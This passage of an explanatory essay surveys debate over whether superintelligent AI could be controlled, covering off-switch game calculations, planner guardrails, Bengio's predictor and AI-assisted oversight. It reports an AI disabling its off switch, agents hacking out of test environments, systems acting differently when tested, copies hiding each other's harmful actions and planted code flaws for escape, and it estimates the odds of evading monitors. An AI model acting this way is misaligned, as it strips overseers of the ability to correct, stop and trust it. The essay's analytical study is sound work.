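Many well-known sceptics do not dispute that superintelligence is possible in principle. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not reach human-level intelligence. But he has said he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people. The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks such models will remain unreliable at reasoning unless engineers combine them with systems that use explicit symbols and rules. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still lacked basic abilities such as continual learning.

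Chollet now belongs to this group too. In his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar rules, and AI scores on them have since risen steeply. The rise doesn't refute his criticism of pretraining, because developers have also added other methods. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he sees the field moving toward systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions. So he expects progress to continue through such systems.

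Showing that present methods cannot produce superintelligence rules it out only until somebody finds better ones, and nobody can say how long that will take. Forecasts have failed in both directions. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but it did not happen. Most of the early optimists about AI were wrong too, and Chalmers thought their failures should make people more cautious. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he considered it more likely than not before 2100. A sceptic who expects superintelligence in ten years and an enthusiast who expects it in two disagree about how urgent the problem is, but both accept that superintelligence will arrive.

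The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on it. He also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, because companies are spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a closer comparison would be preparing to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

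Thorstad gives the best argument for waiting. If superintelligence is far off, safety methods for today's systems may be useless for the systems that eventually matter, just as methods for older, rule-based programs are of little use for neural networks. Later generations will also know more and may have more money. The asteroid case is different because astronomers know what is coming and when. Thorstad's argument is strong for someone confident that superintelligence is at least fifty years away, but much weaker for someone who doesn't know when it will arrive, because they might need the safety methods soon.

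The claim that superintelligence will never arrive is harder to defend, because it needs a reason that applies to every method anyone will ever try. Yampolskiy faces the same difficulty when he says that control is impossible. The arguments from Gödel's theorem, complexity and diminishing returns don't provide such a reason. They may justify giving superintelligence a low probability in the next few decades, but they don't make it unrealistic.

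### Danger without superintelligence

AI might be dangerous even if superintelligence never arrives. Cappelen and colleagues noted that millions of systems with roughly human abilities could also threaten humanity, a possibility some philosophers call supernumerosity. A million copies of one model, running 168 hours a week, would work as many hours as 4.2 million people with forty-hour weeks. If the copies shared what they learned and pursued the same goal, they could do things that no individual could.

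In some tasks, greater numbers do not make up for lower intelligence. A million average chess players voting on each move would still probably lose to a grandmaster, and a million copies of a model may all make the same mistake. But a large and well-organised group of AI systems might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if no member were smarter than a person. Someone who denies that superintelligence is possible would then have to deny that such a group could work together well enough.

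Thorstad welcomes arguments for danger that don't rely on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI becomes powerful slowly, rival projects have more time to compete with any system that tries to take over, and people have more time to react. The systems would also have to succeed by ordinary means such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not destroy humanity. Evidence that AI systems could cause a financial crisis or misfire a missile therefore falls far short of showing that they could end human civilisation.

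He is right that catastrophe is harder to establish this way, though loss of control requires less than extinction. The usual reasons for expecting people to lose control also change, because overseers could hope to foresee the plans of a system no cleverer than they are, and human experts could check its work. But people could not check the work of millions of copies running around the clock, and governments and companies might still hand over so many decisions that they could not take them back.

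## The case that superintelligence could be controlled

People who expect superintelligence but think humans could control it usually rely on the goals engineers would give it, limits on what it could do, or other AI systems that would help people supervise it. Describing a system that people could control isn't enough, because the builders would also have to choose to build that kind.

### Whether a machine would want to dominate

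Yann LeCun has no doubt that superintelligence will come, though not through large language models. Asked at a conference near Delhi in February 2026 whether it might try to dominate the world, he said people expect this because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). He thinks people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, not because they are intelligent. He said machines would want to dominate only "if we hardwire it into them", and that engineers would not do this.

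While he was Meta's AI chief, LeCun wrote that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, The Decoder reported. In an interview (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), he compares future scientists to professors and AI systems to their doctoral students. The students may be better at solving problems, but the professor tells them what to work on. Likewise, he says of AI systems, "we will still be their boss". The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that evolution gave people intelligence and competitiveness together, but that engineers design machines to be useful and have no need to combine the two.

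LeCun and Pinker are right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it. The orthogonality thesis supports them, because if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a superintelligence could have modest goals. But the argument for uncontrollability doesn't assume that AI wants to dominate. The warehouse system described earlier disabled its off switch only because that let it fill more orders. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", made a similar point about AI agents that had recently hacked their way out of test environments. He said the models were "not evil" but "amoral", and were just trying to complete their goals (quoted in Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

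Engineers also don't write the goals of today's leading models by hand. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, thinks training can instil goals nobody intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Further training on people's approval then rewards the model for influencing them. LeCun can accept this argument, because he wants engineers to replace such models with a different kind of system.

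### Guardrails inside the planner

In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Such a system would contain a world model, which predicts the results of actions. To carry out a task, the system would search for a sequence of actions that should achieve its goal. Every sequence would also have to meet extra conditions, called guardrails. A household robot fetching coffee, for example, would reject any route on which it predicted hitting a child.

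LeCun argues that developers can fine-tune language models only on common questions, so the models still fail on unusual ones. A guardrail in the planner would apply to every plan, including those for situations nobody foresaw. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects such systems to be safe by construction, and that he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

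But a guardrail can fail if its predictions or definitions are wrong. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and the planner considers a million harmful plans, about a hundred will get through. If one of those reaches the target more efficiently than any harmless plan, the planner will choose it. A more capable planner considers more plans and so finds more of the guardrail's mistakes. Aircraft don't have this problem because they don't search for gaps in their own safety systems.

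LeCun could reply that engineers will find most of the gaps in weaker systems first, as they did with early aircraft. This is plausible for a robot that fetches coffee, but for a superintelligence it depends on the point disputed earlier, whether lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones.

### Hinton's maternal care

Hinton doesn't believe people can keep control of a superintelligence by "just outthinking" it, Egan reports, so he wants it to care about people as a mother cares about her baby. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our* quotes him telling a Toronto conference that AI systems must "care more about us than they do about themselves". He added that only such systems could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal the best he could do so far.

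One objection is that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code might delete its concern for people. Hinton answered it at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He compared the superintelligence to a mother whose baby is crying. She may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that makes her get up, because she knows the baby would suffer. Häggström's paperclip machine keeps its goal for a similar reason.

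This is a good answer, but a superintelligence would have the same reason to preserve a slightly wrong version of care. If engineers built one that cared about people's comfort but not their freedom, it would have a reason to resist correction. The engineers also might not notice the mistake in time. Hinton himself warned of a "Volkswagen effect", in which an AI system detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior to pass, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

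IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that the maternal instinct may not exist, since many mothers don't bond with their babies at once and often learn to over time. Hinton's proposal requires only that some parents reliably put their children first, whether or not they do so by instinct. But if they do so partly because of experience and social pressure, as Hinton accepts, engineers would have to reproduce more than a single built-in drive.

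### Whether a kind system is a controlled one

If a superintelligence cared for people but would not let them stop it, people would not control it. Hinton's proposal therefore denies the harm premise but largely concedes the uncontrollability premise.

Control can still depend on goals. The army of a democracy could usually overthrow the government, but ministers control it because soldiers stop when ordered to, even if they think the order is a mistake. A general who wanted only the best for his country, and ignored any order he thought harmful, might be a good man, but the government would not control him. People would control a superintelligence in the same way as the army if it stopped whenever they told it to, even if it had the power to refuse.

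Researchers call such a system corrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes the term from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, who wanted AI systems to tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, avoid deceiving their programmers, and repair broken safety measures. The 2026 paper has a narrower aim. In specified circumstances, the system should shut down when people ask it to, and it should not try to prevent them from asking. If its own actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe, it may encourage them to ask.

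### The off-switch game

Russell thinks that a machine that is unsure what people want would have a reason to be corrigible. He calls its situation an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, reduced this to a single decision. A robot built to do what a human values is considering an action worth *U* to her, but it is unsure what *U* is. It has three options:

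- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that the human knows which and judges correctly. The options then have these expected values:

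- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human stops the robot in the cases where it would have done damage worth 20. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about what she values, not because it was programmed to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

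The robot no longer has this incentive if it is certain of *U*. If it is sure that *U* is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. If the human would wrongly press the switch even once in a hundred times, waiting is worth only 9.9, so the robot does better to disable the switch.

An uncertain robot will tolerate some human error. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident.

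| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

This is a problem for anyone who wants to control a superintelligence this way. It would probably soon become confident about what people want and notice how often they make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that adults make too many mistakes to be allowed to switch it off.

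They also derived a general formula for a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgement. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Designers can't simply make the robot extremely uncertain about what people want, because it would then not be much use to them.

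*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examined cases in which the human and the AI each have private information, and found that giving the human more information sometimes makes the AI defer less.

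In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), the problem is a mistake in the robot's program. Carey imagined a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is right. One robot in ten has a sign error, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it rates the risky action above the safe one in either case, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In one game in twenty, the robot is faulty and the risky action is really worth −50. Averaged over all games, the human loses 2.5 per game to these cases, which is more than she can gain from the rest.

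Letting the human order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot decides whether to obey. If engineers hard-code obedience, the human can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting down any robot that ignores her. But the loss returns if the robot can choose a route that never gives her the chance to order a shutdown. Carey concluded that an off switch is needed most when the designers' other precautions have failed, so it should not depend on whether they specified the robot's values correctly. He suggested relying on something smaller that engineers can verify, such as a single module. *Human Control* (2023) likewise gives irrational people and inaccurate starting beliefs as two separate reasons such systems may ignore instructions.

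The off-switch game refutes the claim that a capable system pursuing a goal must resist being switched off. It does not show how to train a large model to have the right uncertainty about what people value and to keep that uncertainty as it learns.

### Drexler's bounded services

Other proposals try to avoid building a single powerful agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could reach superhuman ability as a collection of services, each of which would do a bounded task and then finish. To build a bridge, for example, people might ask one service for designs, a second to look for weaknesses and a third to estimate costs, and then choose a design themselves. None of the services would need a long-term goal. Drexler thought such services could also speed up AI research without any one system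 rewriting itself.

One objection is that somebody could connect the services in a loop and give the collection a goal. The result might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, with the same reasons as any other agent to resist interference. Drexler accepted that people might build such agents, but replied that a well-prepared world would already have superhuman services working on its security, so an agent that arrived later would not necessarily be able to take over. His proposal therefore depends on the safe services coming first and on people using them for defence.

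### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio proposed Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio has since become more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI.

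Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas a language model learns what a person would probably write next. Its training data would mark most text as somebody's claim, and use a separate form for measurements, proofs and other facts that its makers have good grounds to accept. Bengio explained the difference to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, with the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. The system would have to explain why they say so, and the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. People could then ask the system what shape the Earth is and get its own estimate.

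The training would also ignore the effects of the system's answers. For example, it would not reward the system for a weather forecast that kept people dry by causing them to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor "disinterested" because it has no preference about the outcomes its predictions bring about. It could act as a guardrail for an AI agent. When the agent proposed an action, the predictor would estimate how likely the action was to cause specified kinds of harm, and other software would block it if the risk was too high.

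Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and that training does not favour them because it never rewards their consequences. Suppose a disaster required 20 wrong answers, each with a 10 percent chance. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion. If one underlying flaw caused them all, it could be as high as 10 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training produces coordinated errors.

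The proof also explicitly excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse of the predictor. It measures harm by what someone could reasonably infer from the training data, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not provide a finished method for it.

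Companies mostly want agents that do things, and a predictor only answers questions. Bengio replies that people could build an agent from it by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely. He recognises that a clever agent might find actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. LeCun's guardrails face a similar danger. Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. He said in April 2026 that he could extend the guarantees to such an agent, but the proof published in July covers only the predictor.

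According to the same interview, LawZero has raised about $35 million, but a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. It could adapt existing models more cheaply, but then the mathematical guarantees would not apply.

### Intelligence without power

Narayanan and Kapoor want control to depend less on what happens inside an AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to change its surroundings. People determine much of that power when they give a system passwords, money or machinery. They think people should concentrate on keeping AI from acquiring too much power, using methods engineers already know. These include giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and installing circuit breakers that cut it off when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to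 consist of directing and supervising AI.

Some of these safeguards would work regardless of how intelligent the system is. If an AI system runs a chemical plant, a mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure will prevent an explosion even if the system's goals are terrible. A software safeguard is weaker, because a system better at hacking than the people who wrote it might get past it. A rule that requires a manager's approval is weaker still if the system can mislead the manager. So the distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but less clear for a system that can use its intelligence to gain power it was never given.

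### Whether competition would remove the limits

The proposals of Drexler, Bengio, and Narayanan and Kapoor all face the objection that competition favors companies that give AI more autonomy. Suppose a company's AI agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to check each one. The company would need about 17 people to supervise that single agent. A rival that let its agent run unsupervised would save all their wages and could work much faster.

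Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes to be good business, and that regulators can require supervision where the market does not. The history of self-driving cars gives this some support. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after one of them dragged a woman along a street. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, now carries paying passengers in several cities.

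But those accidents were visible, and they hurt the companies responsible. Competition gives much less protection against a system that makes money for years before it does any harm, or whose harm falls mostly on other people. Regulators could still insist on limits, though a country that feared falling behind might relax them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies are so intent on keeping up with each other that they focus on small changes to their current methods. He thinks cutting corners on safety can be rational for each company or country, even though it is bad for all of them. His technical proposal therefore needs political agreement too, and he wants a coalition of countries to agree on safe development.

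### Using AI to supervise AI

Other AI systems might also help people keep control of a superintelligence. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that screens out hostile AI much as a spam filter screens out unwanted email. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast. He argues that an AI system trying to manipulate someone would first have to get past an assistant at least as smart as itself. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so no attacker would keep a decisive advantage for long.

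Hinton raises the standard objection that "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time. If a monitor catches 99 percent of attempts and a system makes a hundred, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. But this assumes the system can keep trying after it is caught. If people shut it down the first time they catch it, only its first attempt can succeed, and the chance of that is 1 percent. Responding firmly to the first failed attempt therefore helps defenders a great deal. It helps much less if many different systems are attacking, since a hundred systems with one attempt each would bring the chance back to 63 percent.

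AI could also help people check work they do not fully understand. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. When checking is hard, a person can ask one AI system to point out flaws in another's work, or judge a debate between two systems arguing opposite sides. A weaker model that people trust can also review everything a stronger one does and pass the most suspicious cases to a human. Once people trust the stronger model, they can use it to help supervise the next.

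The leading laboratories are relying on something like this. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it aimed to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on aligning superintelligence. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic said the same month that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The 2026 statements are about AI research in general, not only safety. But as AI does more of that research, people can check less of it without AI's help.

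### Whether people can trust the helpers

Bengio thinks that using an untrusted AI system to design the next generation is one of the most dangerous things AI companies are doing. He asked them not to do it, because the system might write hidden flaws into the code that would help later versions escape control. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, predicted that companies will say they had the AI monitor itself and it didn't flag anything.

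Adding monitors helps only if they fail in different ways, as with Cappelen and colleagues' layers of protection. Copies of the same model may miss the same harmful actions, and they might also hide each other's harmful actions. Errors can also build up over generations of models. If each new model has a 95 percent chance of being as trustworthy as the one that helped check it, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten generations is about 60 percent.

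Supporters of AI assistance can reply that the first helper does not need to be a superintelligence. It could be a model too weak to carry out a plot, one of Drexler's narrow services, or Bengio's predictor if it works as he hopes. People could test such a helper more thoroughly than anything stronger and use monitors from several developers. But a helper weak enough to trust may also be too weak to understand what a superintelligence is doing. The approach works only if, at every stage, some system is both trustworthy and capable enough to catch the next system's mistakes.

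## Who holds which position, and which claims divide them

Few prominent people accept the argument without reservation, and few reject either premise outright. Most qualify their answer with a date or a condition, and the condition often matters more than which side journalists put them on.

Hinton comes close to accepting both premises as they stand. According to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he warned in November 2026 that people would not control a superintelligent system but it would control them, and that this moment was very close. Aaron Scher of MIRI added a condition: superintelligence would go "catastrophically wrong" if people built it with current methods and understanding, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). MIRI had written earlier that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

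Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also expects superintelligence and fears that people could lose control of it. But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as strongly believing that a good future is possible if the whole industry leaves its "default path". *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun told a meeting in Seoul in October that AI taking over the world is science fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by many others.

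| Who, and when | Will superintelligence come? | Could people control it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2026 | Yes, very soon | No, so it must care about people | 24 Chasa |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Yes, on present trends | Unsure; high risk of losing control within three years | 24 Chasa |
| Aaron Scher of MIRI, November 2026 | Companies are aiming for it | Not with current methods | TVW |
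| Roman Yampolskiy, 2024 | Yes, because AI keeps improving | Not permanently, by any method | Koçak and colleagues |
| Alexandr Wang, November 2026 | Yes, it "is arriving" | Unsure; only if the industry changes course | Common Dreams |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in 2025 | Perhaps shortly after 2027 | Unsure; researchers must learn to read models' inner workings in time | Amadori and colleagues |
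| Yoshua Bengio, quoted in 2025 | Probably within 5 to 20 years | Doubtful for agents, more hopeful for a predictor without goals | Amadori and colleagues |
| Stuart Russell, 2019 | Yes, after several breakthroughs | Not by the usual method, perhaps by another | *Human Compatible* |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, 2024 | Yes, soon after human-level AI, perhaps by 2027 | Yes, if researchers solve alignment | Amadori and colleagues |
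| Yann LeCun, October 2026 | Eventually, from a new kind of system | Yes, by design | 박 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | They doubt that the idea is coherent | Yes, by limiting AI's power | *AI as Normal Technology* |
| Andrew Ng, quoted in 2025 | Not soon; even AGI is "many decades away" | No answer given | Amadori and colleagues |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Never | The question does not arise | *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* |

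Only Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI will never become smarter than humans. Ng thinks such AI is a long way off, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to the concept of superintelligence. Bengio, Russell and LeCun agree more than their public disputes suggest, since all three want engineers to replace the present way of building AI with one that is easier to control. They disagree mainly about how dangerous AI built the present way could become before it is replaced.

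Some of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, though Common Dreams noted that the claim was still unverified. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" if computers still could not fully master driving, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours (both quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Even if correct, one proof would not show that a system greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

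The meaning of "control" varies as much. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, a paper that accepts both premises, holds that control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Someone who asks only for a reliable off switch could call a system controllable even if it fails this standard.

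A single probability for each person would hide these differences. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from 0 percent (LeCun) to about 50 percent (Hinton and Christiano) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy). Amadori and colleagues also list Hinton at 50 percent, but they cite his reply when asked whether he was optimistic that people would find a good way forward: "I'm kind of 50-50 on that." His figure for extinction is 10 to 20 percent. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent includes deliberate misuse and wars between people, neither of which requires AI to escape control.

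### Holding both denials

LeCun doubts that today's AI will become superintelligent, and he expects people to control any AI that does. In Seoul he said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet aircraft, and that AI improves too gradually for one system to suddenly gain superpowers. Forlini (2026) reports his confidence in an article titled *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

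These views are consistent, because his doubt is about language models and his confidence is about the systems he expects to replace them. The two views can also be combined as probabilities. In the earlier example, Anna cut the chance of superintelligence to 0.05 and Ben cut the chance that it would be uncontrollable to 0.04. Someone who made both cuts would put the risk at 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5, or one in a thousand. If a superintelligence were then built, their estimate would rise to 0.02, the same as Ben's.

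The low estimate is sound only if 0.04 is still right in a world where superintelligence exists. This is a problem for LeCun, who expects control because engineers will build guardrails into a new kind of planner. If language models became superintelligent, contrary to his forecast, the superintelligence would not have that design, and he would lose his main reason for expecting control.

He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Yet he has argued that fine-tuning is not enough, because it covers only common questions. The two claims are consistent if today's models are too weak for the gaps to matter. But then the models' weakness keeps people safe, and he made software an exception to that weakness, though it is the field where skill would most help a system break out of its computer.

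A critic switches between the two denials when she answers evidence of rapid progress by saying that AI will be controllable, and evidence of poor control by saying that AI won't get much better. Either reply could be true, but neither addresses the evidence. One can test whether she holds both denials by asking what she would expect about control if her forecast of progress were wrong. She holds both if she can answer without relying on the forecast, and only one if she can't.

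### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori and colleagues group opinions by what people expect advanced AI to do to the world:

- Dominance: whoever builds superintelligence first will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
- Extinction: people will lose control of superintelligence, and will die out or be permanently powerless.
- Replacement: AI will take over much of people's work, but without overturning the basic economic and political order.

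Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept the whole argument, including the harm premise. Adherents of the dominance doctrine deny that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but whoever controlled it could still endanger everyone else. Most adherents of the replacement doctrine expect slower progress, though the doctrine also includes essays by Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that predict very rapid change.

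The scheme has no obvious place for people who think that superintelligence will come, that its makers will control it, and that nobody will use it to dominate the world. LeCun is one of them, since he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Amadori and colleagues nonetheless say he fits their categories fairly cleanly. They quote Amodei under all three doctrines and acknowledge that many experts hedge.

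They also write that "virtually all" experts who consider superintelligence feasible soon believe people could not control it unless researchers first solved alignment. Quotations can show that some experts believe this, but not how many do.

Amadori and Miotti list addresses at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and their two co-authors list addresses at Conjecture, an AI company. Their paper ends with a call for urgent international action. In August 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Miotti and Bilge 2026) publicised a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. The four-author paper presents conquest and extinction as the only futures with superintelligence, a view that would make a campaign against superintelligence easier to win. But it gives sources for its quotations, so readers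 can check them.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), an earlier survey, was more openly partisan, sorting sceptics' objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". But it records a position that the three doctrines leave out. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, said in 2019 that there was a 90 percent chance of things going well by default. He expected AI systems to fail in less serious ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and he expected people to learn from those less serious failures.

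The dominance doctrine also shows that successful control can be a danger. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that the main threat is the power superintelligence would confer, including cheaper ways to make dangerous technologies, whether or not a system escapes. He thought people were wrong to dismiss the risk because they found a rogue superintelligence implausible. LeCun shares part of this concern. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because all the information people receive will pass through AI.

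### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues looked for the premises people disagree about. They used 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which has featured many AI researchers and executives, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke the reasoning into premises. A third, GPT-4.1, checked their work against the source and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

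The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and classified 82 percent of them as real contradictions. They then searched those contradictions for clashing premises and identified the root disagreements, those that would remain even if another disagreement were settled first.

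| Kind of claim | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests talked mostly about facts, but most of their disagreements were about causes and the future. Ten of the optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others said that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. These arguments are versions of the two denials. Twelve pessimists described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people.

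Koçak and colleagues illustrate the method with LeCun and Yampolskiy, whom Fridman interviewed separately in 2024. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models found three root disagreements between the two men:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
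- whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable (a claim about causes)
- whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to new technologies, applies to disasters that allow no second chance (a fact)

Four further disagreements followed from the forecast. The best-known sceptic and the strongest believer in impossibility both consider human extinction unacceptable, and neither denies that superintelligence will come. Their disagreement is therefore almost entirely about control, although how fast AI improves affects whether it can be controlled.

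The percentages are less reliable than they look. Fridman chose the guests, and his conversations lean towards science and technology. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so the models counted nearly the same disagreement many times. The models also had to supply premises that speakers left unsaid, including about a third of the claims about causes. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries and could have missed anything those left out. Recognising an argument is also easier than deciding which of several disagreements is fundamental.

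Despite these faults, the study is good evidence against the idea that optimists and pessimists simply have different values. People can disagree about whether AI will improve gradually regardless of how much they care about human survival.

### A survey of AI experts

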